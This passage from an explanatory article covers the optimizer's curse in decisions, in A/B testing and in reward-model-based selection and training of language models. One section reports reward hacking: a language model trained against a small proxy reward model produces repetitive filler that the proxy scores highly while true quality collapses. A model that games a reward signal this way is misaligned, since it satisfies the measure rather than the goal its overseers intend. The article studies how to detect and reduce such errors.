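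Yu and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which the reward model's errors depend only on unfamiliar features of an answer and the true reward depends only on familiar ones. With normal distributions, Best-of-N loses a fixed fraction of the best available reward, so its regret grows in proportion to M_N, the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. If the penalty measures unfamiliarity accurately enough, giving it a fixed weight keeps regret below a limit that doesn't depend on N. But the true reward from ordinary Best-of-N keeps rising with N in this simplified model, so the model doesn't explain the declines in the experiments.

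### Bayesian reward models and ensembles

A Bayesian reward model measures uncertainty more directly. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model by adjusting a small set of added weights, then approximated the posterior distribution of those weights by a normal distribution centred on their trained values. This gives each answer's reward a normal distribution too, with a larger variance when the score depends on weights that the training data did little to determine. They ranked answers by the mean reward minus a multiple of either the standard deviation, which gives a lower bound, or the variance. Both penalties reduced the harm at large N and performed about equally well.

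This is pessimism rather than shrinkage, even though the reward model is Bayesian. In Yang and colleagues' approximation, the posterior mean of an answer's reward is its original score, so ranking by the posterior mean would be ordinary Best-of-N, and all the improvement comes from the penalty. Shrinkage would require a prior that pulls the scores of unfamiliar answers toward some lower value, and their model of uncertainty doesn't include one.

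An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, for example with different random starting points. A developer can rank answers by their average score, by their lowest score, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, averaging an ensemble did much better than using one reward model. They also showed how to combine an ensemble with uncertainty estimates from each member.

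Ensemble members trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues that selection can favor answers that every member overrates. If the members all overrate an answer by the same amount, they agree, so a penalty for disagreement doesn't lower its score. Ensembles are also expensive, and Yu and colleagues note that organizations typically train only one reward model for each domain.

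*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models designed to separate uncertainty due to randomness in people's preferences from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge. This could make a penalty for uncertainty more precise, since an answer that people disagree about isn't necessarily one that the reward model overrates.

### Results with better reward models

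Most of these experiments used weak reward models, so they may overstate the need for pessimism elsewhere. Gui and colleagues looked for declines in 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, using public data with 32 answers to each prompt. Declines were rare, and all of them occurred in coding tasks.

They also had a language model with 7 billion parameters write 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500. They tested four reward models and found no statistically clear decline in accuracy on either set when the reward model could see the question. When they hid the question, one reward model's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256.

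Results for small samples don't carry over to large ones. Suppose the reward model goes wrong only on the top 0.1% of answers. A sample of 32 answers has a 3% chance of including any of them, but a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

More training data for the reward model also raises the best result selection can achieve, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers and measured the highest gain in true reward that Best-of-N could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. This gain grew roughly linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(ln M) rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 as M increases 500-fold.

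A developer could set the amount of pessimism according to the reward model's errors rather than N. Gui and colleagues describe Best-of-Tails, a method proposed by Hsu and colleagues in 2026, which adjusts the pessimism to how heavy the tail of the scores is. The method doesn't require true rewards, but a developer can't tell from the scores alone whether a heavy tail comes from errors or from a few exceptionally good answers.

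### Why training needs more caution than drawing more answers

A fixed amount of pessimism can be enough if all the answers come from one base policy. The chi-squared penalty works by limiting how much more likely any answer can become. A penalty on individual answers works only if it falls on the ones that the reward model overrates.

A developer who subtracts λ standard errors from each answer's score and wants every lower bound to hold needs a larger λ as the number of answers, N, grows. For a 95% guarantee with normal errors, however, λ rises only from 3.2 at N = 8 to 4.3 at N = 512. Setting λ once for the largest N in use would therefore add little unnecessary caution when N is smaller.

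Training a language model against the reward model is different because it changes the policy that produces the answers. Suppose a developer trains the model to reproduce its own Best-of-8 answers exactly. Applying Best-of-8 to the new model is then the same as applying Best-of-64 to the original. After ten such rounds, the model answers as the original would under Best-of-N with N = 8^10, or about a billion. Its KL divergence from the original policy is up to 20 nats, although the developer never compared more than eight answers at once.

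The guarantees for a fixed penalty depend on error and coverage under the original base policy. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a chi-squared penalty during training can give the same guarantee as their algorithm, but only if it measures distance from that policy. If the developer instead measures each round's distance from the previous round's policy, small permitted changes can add up to a very large one. A KL penalty protects less well even when it measures distance from the original policy, because it can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed.

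Yang and colleagues give an extreme example from training a language model against a small reward model. After a few thousand steps, the gold score began to collapse while the proxy's score kept rising. The trained model's answer to a question about companies that give back to the community ended by repeating words such as "quality" and "integrity" over and over. The proxy scored this answer 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

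Pessimism can still help during training. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) describes training a language model to summarize text. The gold score still declined when the model was trained on the average score of an ensemble, but subtracting a penalty for uncertainty prevented the decline. The penalty may also have kept the model from exploring unfamiliar answers that were good.

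Yu and colleagues' penalty would be harder to use in training than in Best-of-N. If the developer leaves the small network unchanged, the language model can learn to give bad answers that the network wrongly scores as familiar. If the developer keeps retraining the network on the language model's new answers, those answers become familiar and lose their penalty, whether or not they are good.

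## Testing a rule before relying on it

A decision maker can test any of these rules by measuring the chosen actions again and comparing the new results with the forecasts:

1. Fix the rule before seeing any results, including its shrinkage factor or λ and the number of candidates.
2. Use it to make a series of choices, and record the forecast for each chosen action.
3. Measure every chosen action again, with new data that played no part in the choice.
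4. Compare the forecasts with the new measurements, both by original score and by number of candidates.

The new measurements are unbiased unless somebody uses them to choose again. If a company remeasures its ten leading candidates and launches the one that scores best, it needs a third measurement or another correction to forecast that candidate's value.

Remeasuring a random sample of rejected actions also helps. A pessimistic rule can have a perfect record on the actions it chooses while rejecting better ones, and data on the chosen actions alone wouldn't show this.

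### Reading the results

Suppose a company tests website changes in batches of 5, 20 or 100 proposals and picks a winner from each batch. The true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the test errors have the same standard deviation, so the correct shrinkage factor is 0.5. The table shows the winner's average true gain, then the average forecast minus that gain for three analysts who each make a different mistake.

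| Proposals in the batch | Winner's true gain | Gap if k is 0.8 | Gap if the prior mean is 0.6 too high | Gap if k is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | +0.49 | +0.30 | −0.33 |
| 20 | 1.32 | +0.79 | +0.30 | −0.53 |
| 100 | 1.77 | +1.06 | +0.30 | −0.71 |

A shortfall that grows with the size of the search suggests too little shrinkage. A constant shortfall suggests that the prior mean is too high, and results that exceed the estimates by more as the search grows suggest too much shrinkage. If the true gain itself falls in larger batches, as it did in the example with 1% faulty measurements, the company should search less widely or select less strongly.

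Comparing proposals with the same score can show why the shortfall grows with batch size. If the only problem is that k = 0.8 is too high, a proposal that scores 3 has a forecast of 2.4 and a true gain of 1.5 on average, whatever the batch size. The shortfall then grows only because the winners of larger batches score higher. If proposals that score 3 do worse when they come from larger batches, the extra proposals are probably worse to begin with, and the prior needs to change with the number of candidates.

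It takes fewer large batches than small ones to detect a wrong shrinkage factor. If the new measurements are as noisy as the old ones, the average gap for k = 0.8 reaches twice its standard error after about 26 batches of five, or about six batches of 100.

A lower bound needs a different test, since the chosen action's true value should usually be above it. The company should count how often the true value falls below the bound, allowing for errors in the new measurement. If a bound meant to hold 95% of the time holds in every one of 200 decisions, λ is probably larger than necessary.

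### Meta's replications

Mudd and colleagues tested their shrinkage method on 167 real experiments at Meta, each paired with a replication. They compared three ways of estimating an experiment's effect.

| Method | Mean absolute error (×1,000) | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected estimate | 1.280 | 92% |
| Global shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
| Experiment-specific shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

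Global shrinkage uses one prior variance for all experiments. Experiment-specific shrinkage multiplies that variance by a separate factor for each experiment, which is larger when the result is far from the prior mean. If the prior variance and the error variance are both 1, global shrinkage keeps 50% of the result's distance from the prior mean. Multiplying the prior variance by 4 raises this to 80%, so a surprisingly large effect shrinks less. In simulations, global shrinkage did best when its prior was correct, and experiment-specific shrinkage did better when the prior had the wrong mean or the true effects were heavy-tailed.

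The error fell by 12% with global shrinkage and by 21% with the experiment-specific version. This is good evidence that shrinkage improved the forecasts, but not that it removed the optimizer's curse. Shrinkage can reduce absolute error even when nobody has selected anything, and the comparison doesn't show whether the remaining errors were mostly overestimates or underestimates. Coverage was close to 90% for all three methods, so it wouldn't have helped in choosing between them.

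Mudd and colleagues also recommend predictive checking, which can find some faults without a replication. The analyst simulates data from the model and checks whether the real data look unusual in comparison. In the example with 1% faulty measurements, an analyst who assumed normal errors would expect the highest of a thousand scores to be about 5.6, but it is typically around 15. That difference should make the analyst doubt the model before acting on it, although a few exceptionally good actions could also produce such scores.

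### Getting a forecast from one experiment

A decision maker who can't repeat an experiment can get two independent estimates from it by sample splitting. They use one half of the participants to pick the winner and the other half to forecast its performance, so each step has only half the data.

Berman and colleagues compared this with two methods that use all the data for the forecast:

- **Cross-fitting** chooses a winner on the first half and estimates its value on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates.
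- **Bootstrap correction** creates new datasets by drawing participants at random from the original one, with replacement. In each new dataset it picks the winner and notes how far the winner's average exceeds the same option's average in the original data. The mean of these differences, over 200 datasets in their simulations, is the deduction from the winner's estimate.

Suppose an experiment gives each of two versions to 50 people, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and one version is truly better by 0.2. Using all the data to choose a version leads to the worse one 16% of the time, compared with 24% when using half the data. The uncorrected estimate for the version chosen with all the data is 0.048 too high on average. The cross-fitting estimate is 0.016 too low on average, because it measures the value of choices made with half the data. The bootstrap subtracts about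 0.044 from the uncorrected estimate, which removes most of the bias.

The bootstrap does worse if the versions are equally good. The uncorrected estimate is then 0.080 too high, but the bootstrap deducts only 0.056 on average. The original data show a difference between the versions by chance, and the bootstrap treats that difference as real. Selection inflates the winner's estimate less when the versions really differ, so the bootstrap deducts too little. Some variants draw smaller datasets to avoid this, but Berman and colleagues found that these variants can overcorrect if the datasets are too small.

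They judged the methods on seven targets. Six are average bias, mean squared error and confidence interval coverage, each measured against both the winner's own value and the value of the truly best option. The seventh is regret. No method was best on all seven. The next table gives their recommendations for bias and regret, with the difference between the two options measured in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

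| True difference | Bias in the winner's own value | Bias relative to the best option's value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Uncorrected ranking |
| 0.8 | Uncorrected estimate | Uncorrected estimate | Uncorrected ranking |

They also ran simulations calibrated to Optimizely, a platform for testing websites. Each experiment had between 2 and 10 options, and 82% of options had no effect. Shrinkage often had the lowest mean squared error, but the uncorrected ranking again had the lowest regret. A company can therefore use the uncorrected ranking to choose an option and a corrected estimate for its budget.

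That advice depends on the options having similar errors, as they did in these simulations, where every option had about the same number of participants.

Removing bias can also make an estimate more variable. Berman and colleagues warn that a company may then be unable to tell that a new version is better than the one it already uses.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, calculate the bias without holding data back or repeating the optimization. They use a formula that estimates how much the fitted decision depends on the particular data used. They tested it on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, where the investor had to choose how pessimistic to be about the distribution of returns. The uncorrected estimates of cost were too low. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the decision on 80 observations and tests it on the other 20,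 gave estimates that were too high because each decision used less data. The corrected estimates were close to the truth and identified the best level of pessimism. An investor could therefore use them to choose that level, provided new returns come from the same distribution as the old ones.

### False gains from accurate models

Checking is harder when a policy gives different people different treatments. An agency that wants to match refugees to cities can't observe how each person would have done in the other cities. It may use a model to predict those outcomes, choose the assignment with the best predictions, and report the predicted gain. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, call this model-based evaluation. They examined 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that had used data to improve a decision. Of these,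 53 evaluated the improvement this way, and 35 of those used the same fitted model to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

Researchers often defend the practice by saying that the model is accurate, the data come from random assignment, or a second model trained on separate data confirmed the gain. Bastani and colleagues constructed two examples in which all three claims are true but the gain is still false.

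In one example, the outcome rises steadily with the dose, from 0 at a dose of 0 to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data on random doses fits a straight line through the origin. The line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, but it keeps rising up to a dose of 1. The analyst therefore picks that dose and expects an outcome of 0.995, when the true outcome is 0. Fitting another line to separate data doesn't help, because it has the same slope.

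The other example uses a model that includes the truth among its possibilities. There are two locations, A and B, and almost everyone in the data went to B. Each person has a characteristic x, which averages zero, and the true outcome is b × x at either location, plus noise, so moving people does not change their outcomes on average. The analyst's model has one coefficient for the effect of x everywhere and another for its extra effect at B. The data from B show that the two coefficients add up to b, but A has too little data to separate them.

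The analyst uses ridge regression, a form of regularization that penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients to keep the model from fitting noise. Splitting b equally between the two coefficients gives a sum of b²/2, while putting it all on one gives b², so the method sets both to about b/2. The predictions are right at B but only half as large as they should be at A.

If b is 10, a person with x = −1 has a true outcome of −10 at both locations. The model predicts −10 at B but −5 at A, so it recommends A for everyone with a negative x and predicts an average gain of about 0.2 × b, or 2. The model is accurate on the original data because so few people went to A. A second model trained on new data splits the coefficient in the same way and confirms the false gain. Bastani and colleagues make location A rarer as the dataset grows because enough data could eventually correct the error if the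 share of people at A stayed fixed.

Ridge regression is also a form of shrinkage. It gives the posterior mean under a normal prior that treats both coefficients as equally likely to be large. Averaged over that prior, the predicted gain would be correct, because location would often matter as much as predicted. The prior is wrong for a problem in which location doesn't change the effect of x. The false gain would be about 50 times smaller if the prior variance of the extra effect at B were a hundredth of the other coefficient's. Shrinking a model's coefficients, instead of the gains from choosing one option over another, can therefore create a difference between options.

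### The dispute over refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues then simulated refugee matching with 43 locations. A person's chance of finding work was the average of one number for the person and another for the location. Every location was full, so moving people around could not change the expected number of jobs. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 others. Gradient-boosted trees, which the original research on refugee matching used, predicted that these assignments would raise employment by about 60%. Two other kinds of model predicted smaller false gains. Evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data reduced some of these gains but not others.

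An alternative is inverse probability weighting, which uses only people whom the agency had already sent where the new policy would send them. It weights each of them by one divided by the probability of that assignment, so that together they represent everyone. The estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are right and the test data played no part in designing the policy, but it is often very noisy. If 43 locations are equally likely, only about 23 people in a test sample of 1,000 will have an assignment that matches the policy's. With an employment rate of 34%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points.

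A variant, augmented weighting, starts with the model's predictions and uses the matched people's actual outcomes to correct them. It remains unbiased even if the model is wrong, and a good model makes it more precise.

Some of the original researchers replied with real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which compared the models' predictions with both kinds of weighted estimate. The table gives the percentage-point gain in employment from a starting rate of about 34%, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Online" means the method assigns refugees as they arrive.

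| Data and assignment | Model's prediction | Inverse probability weighting | Augmented weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Updated data, all assigned together | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Updated data, online | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |

Bansak and colleagues found no evidence of a winner's curse, since the predictions weren't consistently higher than the weighted estimates. They suggest that regularization may have made their models underestimate the differences between locations, and therefore the gain from matching. Ridge regression had the opposite effect in the constructed example, so an analyst can't predict which way a forecast will be wrong just from knowing that the model was regularized.

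These results make it unlikely that the predicted gains were entirely false, but the intervals are too wide to rule out overestimates of several points. The simulation by Bastani and colleagues shows that the original method could have produced a large predicted gain even if there had been no real one, but it doesn't show that this happened with the real refugees.

### Choosing gains that a test can confirm

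Since a noisy check may fail to confirm a real gain, a decision maker can take the check into account when choosing a policy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, propose a method that considers both a policy's expected gain and its expected z-score, which is the gain divided by the standard error that the check will have. The method has three steps:

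1. Train a model on one part of the data to predict the average and the variance of each person's outcome under each treatment.
2. Calculate the policies that offer the best combinations of expected gain and z-score, and choose one.
3. Evaluate that policy on the rest of the data by inverse probability weighting.

The policies assign treatments at random, starting from the original experiment's probabilities and moving furthest from them for people with large predicted gains and precise outcomes. Staying close to the original probabilities makes the check more precise, because no small group of people gets a very large weight.

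For example, suppose two people would gain equally from a treatment, but one person's outcome is ten times as noisy as the other's. Under simple assumptions, treating both gives an expected z-score of about 2. Treating the person with the less noisy outcome, while leaving the other's chance of treatment almost unchanged, raises the z-score to about 10 but gives up nearly half of the possible gain.

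Bastani and colleagues applied the method to an experiment that sent 22 different text messages encouraging pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccine. They trained a model on about 475,000 people and tested the policies on another 203,000. The model predicted that sending each person the message that looked best for them would raise vaccinations by 20%. In the test group, the measured increase was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. One of the new method's policies had about the same measured increase, but it was significant at the 95% level.

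The new policy's advantage was therefore a more precise estimate, not a larger measured gain. Its predictions were still much too optimistic, so it needed the check as much as the simpler policy did. The researchers also seem to have picked it after evaluating many policies on the same test group, which makes the significance of its gain less convincing. They recommend that users choose one policy before the test.

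This is a form of pessimism because it favours policies close to what people have already tried. It suits an organization that must prove a change is an improvement before adopting it.

### Errors that a test doesn't detect

A second measurement is little use if it repeats the errors of the first. In Senn's simulation, the correct shrinkage factor is 0.2. Suppose that half of the error variance comes from a fault that affects an action the same way every time, such as a survey question that some customers always misread. The two measurements then agree more closely than they would if their errors were independent, and comparing them suggests a factor of 0.6.

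With a thousand candidates, the winner's forecast and its new measurement would both average 4.35. The test would show no disappointment, even though the winner's true value averages only 1.45. Repeating the same measurement more times wouldn't reveal the problem. The decision maker needs a check with different sources of error, preferably one that measures the final goal directly. For instance, a company that chooses changes by their effect on clicks could check whether customers are still buying a year later.

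A test can also miss rare disasters. If one chosen action in 1,000 is disastrous, a test of 167 choices has an 85% chance of including none. Even if 167 independent choices include no disasters, the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate is 1.8%. If each disaster loses 1,000 times as much as an ordinary success gains, a rate of one in 1,000 would cancel the whole benefit. The average gap between forecasts and results would usually look fine until the first disaster happened.
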